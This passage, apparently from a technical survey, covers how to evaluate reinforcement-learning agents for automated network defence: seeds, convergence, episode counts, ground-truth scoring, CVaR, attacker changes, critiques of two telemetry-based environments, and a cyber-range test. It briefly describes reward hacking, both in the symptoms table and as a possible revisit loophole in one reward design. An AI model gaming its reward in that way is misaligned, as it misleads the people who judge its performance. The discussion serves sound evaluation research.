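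The rule is usually the hardest of the three to beat, and it is the one an organisation would otherwise use. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) compared learned defenders with a rule on a network of 37 virtual machines during a two-hour automated attack. The rule acted on every alert, which blocked the attacker but made many machines unavailable. One of the learned defenders consistently had a lower total cost than the rule. Five people with experience of reading logs had the lowest cost and handled false alarms better than any automated defender. The group was small, but the result shows that a learned policy can beat a rule and still do worse than the staff it would replace.

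### Many training runs

Chance affects the neural network's starting weights, the actions the agent tries and the moves the attacker makes during training. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices, so runs with different seeds produce different policies. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP with three seeds and otherwise identical settings. The policies scored −317, −219 and −190, so a team that trained only once could have reported any of these scores.

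McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. The three KEEP scores have a standard deviation of about 66 points. If that figure is typical, the uncertainty in the average score would shrink as follows:

| Training runs | 95% interval around the average |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±165 |
| 5 | ±83 |
| 20 | ±31 |
| 50 | ±19 |

KEEP and H-MARL are 51 points apart, and five runs would be too few to separate them. With 20 runs of each method, the interval around the difference would be about ±43, just narrow enough to separate them. Three scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the number of runs needed could be quite different.

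Averages can also combine good runs with failed ones. Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents with the sparse positive reward on a 50-machine Yawning Titan network in which the turn order varied. The agents averaged 27 compromised machines, while the best had only 0.94, so training could find a good policy but rarely did.

A company that needs only one defender can reasonably pick the best of its 25 trained agents. It should then test that agent again on new episodes, because the top score in a group is partly due to luck.

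Repeating runs is expensive. The experiments by Bates and colleagues, including preliminary runs, took about 1,478 processor-days.

Bates and colleagues measure the spread between runs with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They first subtract the mean from each run's reward and divide by σ. If σ is the standard deviation across the same runs, this division removes the size of the spread, and the result only shows whether a few runs are far from the rest. Plotting every run avoids this problem.

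### Showing that learning has levelled off

Training has converged when further training no longer changes the policy's performance much. The usual evidence is a plot of performance against training steps, with an interval showing the spread between runs. McFadden and colleagues trained 20 agents in MiniCAGE with each of four groups of settings, for 2.5 million steps. By then, performance had levelled off with the default settings and with a different clipping limit, which controls how far each update can move the policy. Performance was still improving with a different learning rate or discount factor, so ranking the four groups at that point would compare agents that had converged with agents that had not.

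Stopping training early can reverse a ranking. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP with and without the check that prevents it from sending orders to busy agents. After 100 updates, the version without the check scored higher with all four seeds, by 454 to 1,654 points. From 200 updates onward, it scored lower with all four.

The ranking of the three longer KEEP runs also changed during training. The run that ranked first at the end, at −190, had ranked last after 800 updates, at −399, when the other two were at −336 and −341. The run that ranked last at the end had hardly improved between 800 and 2,000 updates, and a team with only that curve could easily have concluded that training had converged.

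The engineer can decide when to stop training by saving the policy at regular intervals and testing each version on the same set of episodes. Two tests of an unchanged KEEP policy over 100 episodes differed by up to 14.9 points, so a smaller difference between two saved versions may be noise.

### How many test episodes

A trained policy can score differently each time it is evaluated. KEEP samples its actions from learned probabilities, and Rice and colleagues found that this randomness caused 88.9% of the variation between episodes. The official evaluation script fixes the seed for the network but not for the policy, and the same two-episode command returned −196.5 the first time and −181 the second.

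With 100 episodes, KEEP's average score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, detecting that difference would take about 1,400 episodes for each entry.

Researchers should also report how the policy chooses actions. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action, its score fell from −187 to −552.

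Readers also need to know what a "±" refers to, because published tables give KEEP both ±1.42 and ±84. The first is the spread between the averages of three test runs of a retrained copy, and the second is apparently the spread between single episodes.

### The ground-truth score

The tests so far could all use the training reward, but the reward can be misleading even when the simulator works correctly. Many environments calculate the reward at the end of each step. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened.

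To avoid this, the score that Bates and colleagues used to compare rewards also counts compromised hosts during the step. For step *t*, this ground-truth score is

$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\; m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

Here *m* labelled "intra" is the number of compromised hosts after the first side has moved in a step, and *m* labelled "end" is the number after both have moved. In the paper's example, three hosts are compromised during the step and the defender's action reduces the number to two, so the score is max(3, 2) = 3. Lower scores are better.

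An agent's training reward and its ground-truth score can differ widely. When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, agents trained with the sparse positive reward got 100 points in 100 steps, the highest possible total. Their ground-truth score was 0.9, because the attacker took a machine in 90% of steps and the defender restored it each time. No defender can score below 0.9 in that setting, so the score should be compared with the best achievable value as well as with zero.

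The score weights all hosts equally, so a compromised payroll server counts the same as a compromised workstation. If the defender clears one workstation while the attacker compromises another, the score can be 1 even though both were compromised at some point in the step. Bates and colleagues intend the score only for training and evaluation, because it uses hidden state that a real network doesn't provide.

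Other metrics also depend on when the state is read. Rice and colleagues calculated the share of KEEP's Restores that hit a compromised host. They first read the state after the Restore had finished, when the host was already clean, so they counted every successful Restore as a mistake and got a figure below 1%. Using the state one step earlier gave 45.6%. A looser test, which requires only that the defender had seen evidence of an attack on the host, gave 71.6%. A paper that reports "recovery precision" therefore needs to specify which test it used.

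Hicks and colleagues recommend recording which hosts the attacker reaches and how. The payroll company would also record the measures of success from its problem statement.

### Conditional value at risk

A defender that is good on average can still fail badly now and then. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the measure behind the risk bound in the MiniCAGE reward comparison: the average result in the worst cases, usually the worst 5%. For a result *X* where higher is better, such as total reward, the formula is

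$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

The value at risk (VaR) is the cut-off below which a fraction α of the results fall. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 test episodes, CVaR is the average of the 50 lowest rewards. For compromised hosts, where higher is worse, CVaR is the average of the 50 highest counts.

Suppose the payroll company tests two policies for 1,000 episodes each. The first averages one compromised machine in each of 950 episodes and eight in each of the other 50. The second averages 1.5 in every episode. The first has the better overall average, 1.35 against 1.5, but many companies would choose the second because its CVaR is 1.5 and the first policy's is 8.

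A worst-case figure needs many episodes. With 100, the worst 5% is five episodes, and one unusual result could change their average considerably. Evaluators should also specify whether the cases are episodes or trained policies. If a team trains 25 agents and averages each one's results first, the worst 5% is roughly one agent, and the figure leaves out the other agents' bad episodes.

### Changing the turn order

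McFadden and colleagues measured how much MiniCAGE defenders rely on the turn order by training them with one order and testing them with another. The best possible score is zero. "Mixed" means the order is random.

| Order in training | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first | Tested with mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
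| Mixed | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

The defender trained to move first scored −17.2 when it moved first and −72.7 when it moved second. The defender trained to move second lost only about five points when it moved first.

The strategies that Bates and colleagues observed in Yawning Titan suggest a reason. With the sparse positive reward, agents that moved first placed a decoy in 99% of steps so that the attacker would run into it, which depends on acting before the attacker. Agents that moved second constantly used the restore action, which works in either order.

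In MiniCAGE, the defender that always trained with the attacker moving first scored −18.3 when tested on a mixed order, better than the −24.6 of the defender trained on a mixed order. The 95% intervals don't overlap. Random order is still a sensible test, but it may be better to train with the attacker moving first.

Bates and colleagues also compared turn orders in Yawning Titan, but they tested each agent with the order it had trained on. Their varying order switches between attacker first and defender first at every step, which sometimes gives the attacker two moves in a row. With PPO, this made the average number of compromised machines worse for all five rewards:

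| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Varying order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 |
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 |
| Dense negative | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 |
| Sparse negative | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 |
| Complex dense | 5.65 | 3.99 | 13.24 |

There were exceptions with the DQN algorithm. Its sparse positive agents had 1.42 compromised machines with the varying order and 2.12 when the defender always moved first. The effect therefore depends partly on how well the algorithm learns, not only on how hard the order is to defend against.

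### Changing the attacker

Testing a defender against the attacker it trained on shows whether it learned that problem. Nyberg and colleagues point out that this is common practice, although it doesn't test how the policy copes with change. In their second MiniCAGE experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained defenders against the direct attacker (B-line), the wandering one (Meander) or both:

| Attacker in training | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against both |
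|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained against B-line scored −19.0 against B-line and −104.1 against Meander. A defender trained against both attackers did better than each specialist against the attacker that specialist had not trained against. In the test against both attackers, however, it did almost no better than a specialist, scoring −60.2 (interval −65.8 to −54.7) compared with −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3).

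The defender trained against both attackers also did worse than each specialist did against the attacker it was trained on. Using the matching specialist for each attacker would average −40, much better than the combined defender's −60.2, so the combined defender has not learned everything the two specialists learned. Longer training or a memory of past observations might close the gap, since the policy has to work out which attacker it is facing.

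An attacker can do much more damage without any new techniques. Rice and colleagues kept the standard CAGE 4 attacker's list of actions but changed how often it chose each one. Their version, Wrecker, escalates its access sooner and keeps returning to disrupt hosts it already controls. Against it, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843.

Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against eight other scripted attackers, but seven of them did less damage than the standard one. A defender can therefore pass many "unseen attacker" tests without facing a harder opponent.

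A rule that reads the simulator's hidden state helps show how demanding a test is. When Rice and colleagues let such a rule order extra Restores for KEEP against the standard attacker, the score changed by −5.5 or +12.5 points, depending on how often the rule could step in. Neither change was clearly distinguishable from noise, so the standard test leaves a defender little room to improve by restoring the right hosts. Against Wrecker, judging from their figures, the rule alone scores about −275, far better than KEEP's −1,116.

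A policy's design may also affect how well it copes with new attackers. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) tested a graph-based defender and the CARDIFF entry, without retraining, against two new CAGE 2 attackers, Sleepy-B-line and Sleepy-Meander. The graph-based defender was better at exploiting the new attackers' weaknesses. This is useful evidence of adaptability, but weaker attackers like these are a milder test than an attacker like Wrecker.

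### How often papers omit these checks

The 66-paper review by McFadden and colleagues measured how often published work on reinforcement learning in security has these problems:

| Problem | Fully present | Partly present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear evidence that learning had levelled off | 28 papers | 19 papers | 71.2% |
| Missing hyperparameters (training settings) | 21 papers | 24 papers | 68.2% |
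| No proper analysis of variance between runs | 38 papers | 6 papers | 66.7% |
| Conditions that change, such as the attacker's behaviour, not handled | 23 papers | 13 papers | 54.5% |
| Gains that the learned policy may not explain | 15 papers | 18 papers | 50.0% |

The first three rows count what papers report, so they may miss unpublished checks. The last row is the least certain of the five, because the two reviewers initially agreed on only 74.2% of papers. Six of the 15 papers with fully unexplained gains acknowledged the problem but did not try to separate the policy's contribution from the environment's.

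Comparisons within a single benchmark have similar gaps. Rice and colleagues examined five published tables of CAGE 4 results, and none gave enough information to compare its scores with those in another table. They ask anyone publishing a score to state:

- the exact version of the policy and code, and whether it is the released version or a retrained one;
- how the policy chooses actions, the seeds, the number of episodes and what the spread refers to;
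- the scenario and the scoring rule;
- the attacker;
- whether action counts refer to orders sent or actions carried out.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

Some of these problems show up in an ordinary training log, and others appear only when the engineer changes something on purpose.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A random agent scores almost as well as the trained one | The environment is easy, or the available actions do most of the work | Give the random agent the same actions, then try a stronger attacker |
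| The trained agent is no better than doing nothing | Penalties for acting exceed the damage they prevent, or useful rewards are too rare | Work out the total reward for one correct containment and for waiting |
| Reward rises, but so do compromised hosts or lost work | Reward hacking | Plot the ground-truth score and successful user logins beside the reward |
| Reward is perfect, but the attacker keeps getting in | The reward covers only the end of each step | Count compromised hosts during the step as well |
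| Nearly all actions are of one type | The action has no cost, or there are no users to disrupt | Count actions by type and host, then add user agents |
| The agent almost never restores a healthy host | A magic observation | Name the sensor behind each field, then retrain without the doubtful ones |
| Many orders have no effect | Agents are busy, or actions fail without a signal | Compare the orders sent with the actions carried out |
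| Runs with identical settings end far apart | Chance in training, often with rare rewards | Train with at least 20 seeds and plot every run |
| One policy's score changes from test to test | Too few episodes, or no seed for the policy's own choices | Fix both seeds and add episodes |
| Two methods swap places after more training | Training stopped too early | Test saved versions well past the point where the curve looks flat |
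| The average is good, but a few episodes are disastrous | A rare situation that the policy handles badly | Calculate CVaR and replay the worst episodes |
| The score collapses when the attacker moves first | The policy relies on acting before the attacker | Test with both fixed orders and a random one |
| The score collapses against a new attacker | The policy learned one script | Keep some attackers out of training, including one designed to do more damage |
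| The policy does much worse in the emulator | The simulator gets the effect of an action wrong | Run the same sequence of actions in both |

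## Two published environments examined step by step

Two published environments start directly from telemetry, one from memory snapshots and the other from Sysmon logs. Their papers describe the designs in enough detail to check how much of that telemetry reaches the agent and whether the reported results measure defence.

### A memory investigation as 67 stages

Dunsin, Ghanem and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for an efficient and effective malware investigation*, set up 13 virtual machines, each with a different version of Windows. They took a memory snapshot of each machine before and after infecting it with a different piece of malware, producing the 26 snapshots in London Metropolitan University's dataset. Ten of the 13 malware samples, including WannaCry, Cerber and Locky, are ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment.

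The researchers examined all 26 snapshots by hand with Volatility and drew a diagram of the steps an investigator would follow. They then turned the diagram into an environment with 67 states and up to ten actions. Dunsin (2024), in *Towards an Optimised and Adaptive Automation of Post-Incident Malware Investigation*, the doctoral thesis on the same project, explains what some of the states mean:

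| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The investigation begins |
| 5 | WinPmem, a memory-capture program, is installed |
| 10 | The memory snapshot is complete |
| 15 | Volatility has identified the operating system |
| 34 and 37 | The investigation ends with a program classed as malicious or benign |

The agent moves between these stages by running the next tool, debugging an error or starting again. Dunsin defines a state as a stage of the investigation, and it does not include what the tools found. An agent that has just listed the running processes is in the same state whether the list includes WannaCry or only ordinary Windows programs.

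The environment looks up the consequences of each action. In Dunsin's example, action 4 in state 22 always leads to state 43, with a reward of −0.04. The code draws a random number at each step, which could make other transitions uncertain. The step function doesn't run Volatility or open a snapshot. The commands for the real tools are in a separate list, and the function that builds them uses a fixed process number, 340, so the agent doesn't choose which process to examine, which is a large part of an investigator's job.

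Training would therefore go exactly the same way with 26 different snapshots, unless they led the researchers to draw a different diagram.

### What the agent learns and what it earns

The learning method is Q-learning with a table. The table has a row for each state and a column for each action, 670 numbers in all, and each number estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that state. After every step, the algorithm updates one number:

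$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how far each step moves the estimate. With α = 0.4 and a table of zeros, a step with a reward of −0.04 changes its entry to −0.016, and a final step with a reward of +4 changes its entry to 1.6. Over many episodes, the effect of the +4 spreads back through the table to the stages that lead to it.

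Dunsin and colleagues compared three versions of the reward. Two subtract 0.04 per step and one subtracts 0.1, to discourage unnecessary steps. The papers describe rewards of +2 or +4 for ending the investigation, with the larger one meant for accurate early verdicts. But in the code that Dunsin describes for the best-performing version, the agent gets +4 whenever an episode ends, whichever verdict it reaches, with no check on whether the program was malicious.

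The best policy is then to reach a verdict in as few steps as possible. With the discount factor of 0.95 in Dunsin's code, a verdict after 10 steps is worth 2.23 and one after 15 steps is worth 1.54, whether the verdict is right or wrong.

### What the 94% measures

Dunsin and colleagues report 94% accuracy in identifying malware and call this notably higher than traditional detection methods usually achieve. Their accuracy function compares two lists of 67 actions. One contains the action that the researchers consider ideal in each state, and the other contains the action that the agent learned. The agent matched the list in 63 of the 67 states, which is 94.0%. (With 62 matches, the figure would be 92.5%, and with 64 it would be 95.5%.)

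The score therefore measures how well the agent reproduced the researchers' procedure, and its calculation uses no snapshots or malware samples. It can't be compared with an antivirus program's detection rate, which is the share of malicious files the program catches.

The score is also a flawed measure of the procedure because it counts every state equally, although mistakes matter far more in some states than in others. In the paper's example, the ideal action in state 0 is 0 and the learned one is 2, so the agent departs from the list in the state where every investigation begins.

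Some matches could occur without any learning. When every entry in the table is zero, the standard function for finding the largest entry returns the first one, action 0. An untrained agent would therefore match the researchers' list in every state where the ideal action is 0. The share of such states, which is easy to calculate from the list, is the baseline for judging the 94%.

The researchers also used the same list to choose their settings. They tested all 33 combinations of three reward versions and 11 learning rates from 0.001 to 0.9, and a reward of +4 for ending with a learning rate of 0.4 worked best. Because this setting was chosen for having the best score on that list, the score probably overstates its performance somewhat.

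The comparison of learning speeds is doubtful too. Dunsin's code stops a training loop when an update changes a table entry by less than 0.002. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step penalty changes its entry by only 0.0004, so the loop would stop and display a message that it had reached its target.

### The comparison with human experts

Dunsin and colleagues also conclude that the agent was much faster than human experts. They represented the expert by timing forensic commands, such as listing processes and scanning the Windows registry, on Google's Colab cloud service and on a fast Windows machine. They did this for the WannaCry, Cerber and Cridex malware.

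The agent's times also came from applying the Colab measurements to the commands on its learned path. If each command took the same time in both cases, the agent could only have been faster than Colab by running fewer commands. That would be a real saving if the skipped commands were unnecessary, but the comparison doesn't test whether the shorter path still finds the malware. It also leaves out the time a person spends reading the results and deciding what to check next, steps the agent doesn't perform.

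The researchers report no test of whether the agent recognises unseen malware. The closest they come is with Cridex, which was not among the 13 samples used for the diagram, but they only timed commands on it.

Dunsin, Ghanem and colleagues (2024) are more cautious in a shorter paper on the same environment, *A Novel Reinforcement Learning Model for Post-Incident Malware Investigations*. They write that performance depends on the diversity of the malware samples and that the model needs broader datasets. More snapshots would help a detector, but the 94% doesn't depend on the snapshots.

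The project shows that an investigation procedure can be written as an MDP, and that Q-learning recovers most of the procedure from rewards. It also produced a reusable set of snapshots.

### Using the 26 snapshots to test a defender

According to London Metropolitan University, the dataset's metadata give the infection status and malware type for each snapshot. This information is enough to turn the procedure into a small test of defence without changing most of the environment.

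The tools would have to run on a real snapshot, and the state would need to include what they find. It could start with three findings: injected code, an unexplained network connection, and an unfamiliar program set to run when Windows starts. Each could be "not checked", "found" or "not found", which gives 27 combinations. With the 67 stages, that makes 1,809 states, still few enough for a table.

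The agent would isolate the machine or return it to its user instead of giving a verdict. The reward would depend on the label, for example +4 for the right response and −4 for the wrong one. Each step's penalty could be proportional to the time its command takes, so that the agent learns which checks are worth waiting for.

With so few snapshots, the best test is to train on 12 machines, test on the remaining one and repeat this for all 13, which gives 26 responses. If 24 were correct, the score would be 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 99%. That interval is wide, but the score would measure how well the agent handles machines it wasn't trained on. The baselines should be an agent that isolates every machine, which would score 50%, and an ordinary classifier that gets the results of every tool. A snapshot doesn't change while the agent examines it, so choosing the order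 of the checks can save time but can't give the agent information the classifier lacks.

The infected snapshot always came after the clean one, so an agent could do well just by recognising that a machine had been running longer. Taking another clean snapshot after the same delay would show whether the agent does this.

### Sysmon logs as a graph

SubstratumGraphEnv, by Adewunmi and colleagues, puts recorded events into the agent's observation. It turns Sysmon logs into a graph. Nodes are typically processes, and an edge runs from a parent process to something it started or changed, such as another process, a file or a registry entry. Node features include the process name, how long the event lasted and the integrity level, which is the degree of trust Windows gives a process.

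The researchers built one graph from each of two public datasets. The smaller dataset is MITRE's *Data from a BRAWL Automated Adversary Emulation Exercise* (2017). According to the project description in FRDCSA's *brawl-public-game-001*, MITRE built a small company network and ran a single game on it, using its automated program Caldera as the attacker. The larger dataset, Cerberus Traces, contains events from Windows machines running both malicious and harmless software.

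| | BRAWL | Cerberus Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 104 | 6,033 |
| Edges | 227 | 7,446 |
| Average edges leaving a node | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance that a random move follows an edge | 1 in 48 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Where the agent starts | TrustedInstaller | execsc |
| Where it has to go | An IPv6 address | Procmon |

The agent is at one node and picks any node in the graph as its next destination, but the move is valid only if an edge leads there. The graph is a finished recording, so a move changes only the agent's position. The agent can't stop a process, isolate a host or raise an alert. Its observation covers the whole recording, including events that came after the process it is at.

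The neural network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, then averages all the nodes into a single vector. According to Adewunmi and colleagues, the observation contains the node features, the edges and the size of the graph. If none of the features marks the agent's current position, the vector is the same at every step, so the policy receives the same input whether the agent is at PowerShell or at Google's software updater. Adding one feature, equal to 1 for the current node and 0 for the others, would prevent this.

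### The reward and its preset destination

The reward is dense, with one term far larger than the others:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step | A small penalty |
| Choosing a node that no edge leads to | A further −0.5 |
| Choosing a node outside the graph | −1 |
| Following an edge | An amount based on how often the parent and child interact |
| Moving to a process with a higher integrity level | +100 |
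| Moving to a process with a lower integrity level | A penalty |
| Reaching a node that many others lead to | A bonus proportional to its share of connections |
| Reaching the end node | +5,000, and the episode ends |

Adewunmi and colleagues later made the penalties for invalid moves ten times larger and the penalty for moving to a lower integrity level 100 times smaller. They also replaced the penalty for frequently used edges with one that grows each time the agent revisits a node.

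The revised version may have a loophole. Both graphs contain cycles, so the agent might be able to go back and forth between a less trusted process and a more trusted one, earning +100 on each lap. The growing penalty for revisiting nodes limits this, but perhaps not enough. If the penalty rises by 0.5 per visit, the smallest setting the researchers tried, and each lap revisits two nodes, the agent would gain points on about the first 100 laps. It would earn around 5,000 points in total before discounting, as much as for reaching the end node.

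A more basic problem is the choice of end node. To get a plausible attack path, the researchers used a program to find the longest path in each graph after merging its cycles, but a path's length does not show whether an attacker took it. In BRAWL, the path begins at TrustedInstaller, a part of Windows that installs updates, and ends at a network address. In Cerberus Traces, it ends at Procmon, short for Process Monitor, a Microsoft tool that Dunsin lists among those investigators use to watch malware run. An agent on this graph earns the 5,000 points for reaching Procmon, which was probably there because someone was recording the machine.

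The bonus for well-connected nodes has a similar weakness. The best-connected nodes in BRAWL include conhost, cmd and PowerShell, which are normal parts of Windows that both attackers and almost all administrators use.

Finding a route between two known nodes doesn't require learning either, because a standard search algorithm can check all 7,446 edges of the larger graph in a fraction of a second.

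### The training figures

Adewunmi and colleagues trained the agent with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network, the actor, chooses the moves and another, the critic, predicts the total future reward. The value loss is the average squared difference between the critic's prediction and the estimate of the return it was trained to match.

| | BRAWL | Cerberus Traces |
|---|---|---|
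| Average reward | −18.42 | −4.66 |
| Average value loss | 1.21 × 10¹¹ | 4.58 × 10⁸ |
| Standard deviation of value loss | 1.01 × 10¹³ | 6.87 × 10⁸ |
| Average policy loss | 0.09 | 0 |

The square root of the value loss gives the critic's typical error in points. For BRAWL it is about 348,000, or 70 times the bonus for reaching the end node, which the agent can earn only once per episode. The actor learns from the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted. With errors this large, the bonus changes that difference by only about 1.4%, so the agent gets almost no usable signal from the one outcome the reward was designed to encourage.

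Some errors were far larger than the average. The standard deviation is 83 times the mean, and if both describe the same set of records, at least one record must have had a value loss of about 8 × 10¹⁴, an error of some 29 million points. The critic's predictions evidently grew out of control in some runs. Dividing all the rewards by 5,000 and limiting the size of each update are common remedies.

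By the researchers' figures, the BRAWL graph is about 100 times denser than the Cerberus graph and has more edges per node. This contradicts their suggestion that BRAWL was harder because its graph is sparser.

They describe the Cerberus run as stable and quick to converge. Its value loss fell steeply and levelled off after about 1,200 steps, but the typical error was still about 21,000 points, four times the bonus. The run may also have looked stable because the critic had little to learn. An agent choosing nodes at random would make about one valid move in the run's 4,710 steps, so the critic would see almost nothing but the same small penalty. A policy loss of zero would also fit an agent that wasn't improving.

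The environment already stores the edges, so it could easily prevent these wasted moves by masking every node that the current node has no edge to.

Speed is another limit. The Cerberus run took 10 hours and 42 minutes, or about eight seconds per step. At that speed, the 2.5 million steps that Bates and colleagues used would take about 237 days. Every attempt to run several copies in parallel ended early when the graphics card ran out of memory.

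Adewunmi and colleagues set out only to show that building a reinforcement-learning environment from operating-system logs is feasible, and their results mostly support this. The BRAWL version produced valid observations and handled its episodes correctly in 542 experiments, and the larger version ran for almost 11 hours. They don't claim that the agent detects attacks, and they name reward design and the choice of events as the main unsolved problems.

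### Giving the agent an attack to stop

The smallest change that would connect this environment to security is to take the end node from a record of an attack. Public datasets of such records exist. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in the US has recorded two-week exercises on networks of 10 and 22 Windows workstations. Its staff worked with the attackers to label the malicious activity, and stored the labels as graphs in the format of NetworkX, the library that SubstratumGraphEnv already uses. Cyber Science Lab's *Windows-APT 2025 Dataset* (2026) contains Sysmon and network records of 36 staged attack scenarios.

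With a labelled end node, the agent would practise tracing an attack. To practise defence, it also needs an action that changes what happens next, and the simplest is stopping a process. The environment would release events in the order they happened, and the agent could wait or stop any process it had seen. Since the graph records what each process started, the environment could then delete all later events that descend from the stopped process.

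In the payroll company's intrusion, for example, stopping PowerShell in time would remove the password theft and everything after it.

Suppose the reward subtracts 1 for every malicious process that runs and 3 for every harmless process the agent stops. If a suspicious process would start *k* more malicious ones, stopping it is worthwhile when the probability *p* that it is malicious satisfies

$$kp > 3(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{3}{3+k}$$

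The agent should act above a probability of 43% if four malicious processes are still to come, but wait for 75% if only one is. Timing now matters, so the task is sequential in a way that walking through a finished graph is not.

This is still a replay, so stopping a process always works unless the environment lets the attack resume from another process in some episodes. The test should use attacks held out of training, and a suitable baseline would be a rule that stops any PowerShell process that Word starts.

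## Moving an agent from simulation to a live network

A policy usually performs worse outside the environment it trained in. Du and Kiekintveld cite a success rate of only 66% for policies that trained in CybORG's simulator and then ran in its emulator. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved attack agents between platforms without retraining them. The agents' win rate fell from 60.5% where they had trained to 45.2% after the move, though it did not fall when the platforms were closely matched.

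They also moved attackers into emulated virtual machines and compared them with attackers trained for that setting. The two groups behaved much alike, with a divergence of 0.085 on a scale from 0 (identical behaviour) to 1. This measures only which actions the policies chose, and some of those actions may no longer work in the new setting.

### The two parts of the gap

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the training network and the real one, including its hosts, users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from the choices that turn a network into a reinforcement-learning task: what the agent observes, which actions it has, how long a step lasts and what earns a reward. An agent trained on a working company network with real intruders would have no virtualisation gap, but its designer would still have to make those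 choices.

Either gap can ruin a policy by itself. Suppose the payroll company's simulator has the right alert format, the right commands and a reward that counts lost working time, but does not model the dependency of all 40 workstations on one login server to check passwords. The agent learns that isolating this server for 30 minutes loses half an hour of one administrator's work. On the real network, nobody can log in, and the company loses up to 20 hours of work.

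The modelling gap caused a failure in the cyber-range study by Nyberg and colleagues, which ran real software on virtual machines. In the first version, when the defending agent blocked a machine's traffic to the rest of the network, the machine could no longer send alerts to the monitoring server, so the agent could no longer observe it. The fault was in how the action was defined, so a more realistic network would not have helped.

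Du and Kiekintveld train their agent directly in their emulated network instead of a hand-written simulator. At five seconds per step, one network can supply about 52,000 steps in three days, whereas the 2.5 million steps that Bates and colleagues used would take 145 days. The agent can learn from so few steps because it builds a model of the network during training and does most of its practice inside that model. Training in the emulated network narrows the virtualisation gap but doesn't close it, because the users and attackers are still programs.

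### A two-hour attack on 37 machines

The September 2026 study by Nyberg and colleagues is the largest test of defenders on a running network that they could find. The earlier studies they compare it with all used fewer than ten hosts. Nyberg and colleagues trained their defenders in a simulator and tested them in Crate, a cyber range (a facility for building virtual networks for exercises) that belongs to the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The test network has 37 machines, most running Windows, in four subnets behind one firewall. It represents an organisation that maintains equipment, buys spare parts and stores salary records.

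Simulated employees exchanged emails, opened files and used internal web pages on a schedule. A simulated administrator sometimes ran commands remotely on other machines, much as an intruder would. The attacker, Lore, is a program that chooses its own attack steps. In its "guided" setting, Lore took the fastest route to the payroll server. Its "exploratory" setting picked machines more randomly and had more types of attack. With no one defending, Lore needed about two hours to reach its goals, so each episode lasted two hours.

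Before each episode, the researchers also removed machines chosen at random from a set of three. The guided attacker never targeted these machines, and removing them had no significant effect on any defender's score. The learned policies kept working as the number of machines changed, which a fixed vector would not allow, but this was a mild test of a changing network.

Every 30 seconds, the defender could power off a machine, block its traffic to other subnets or wait. It had no command for reconnecting a machine. An outside party had rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each step, a compromised machine added its confidentiality and integrity ratings to the defender's penalty, a powered-off machine added its availability rating, and a blocked machine added half its availability rating.

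For a workstation, these penalties are 7, 5 and 2.5. An agent that blocks a healthy workstation ten minutes into the episode loses 550 points by the end, while one that leaves a compromised workstation alone loses 1,540. If a block always worked and the intruder never spread, blocking would be worthwhile when the chance of compromise was above 36%.

The researchers tested two graph-based learned policies, each trained for two million simulated steps. One trained on perfect alerts, and the other with a 1% chance of a false alarm or a miss for each possible attack step. They compared these with two baselines, a rule that acts against any machine with an alert and a defender that does nothing. Each of the four ran for about 30 episodes. Five people with experience of reading logs also each did the task once, using a monitoring dashboard and a simple web form.

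These are the average costs with simulated employees present, where lower is better:

| Defender | Exploratory: attack | Exploratory: defence | Exploratory: total | Guided: attack | Guided: defence | Guided: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Policy trained on perfect alerts | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
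| Policy trained with errors | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

The policy trained on perfect alerts did worse than the rule against both attackers and in the runs without employees. Only the policy trained with errors beat the rule. In runs with no attacker, the researchers measured a false-alarm rate of 1.7% per attack step without employees and 3.3% with them. So even the policy trained with errors had trained with less than a third of the false alarms it faced, and training at the measured rate is an obvious next experiment.

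Against the guided attacker, doing nothing led to a lower total penalty than any automated defence, because this attacker takes over few valuable machines and every response disrupts work. The better policy would outperform doing nothing only if the penalty for compromised machines were about 3.4 times as high. Without employees to set off false alarms, a 25% increase would be enough.

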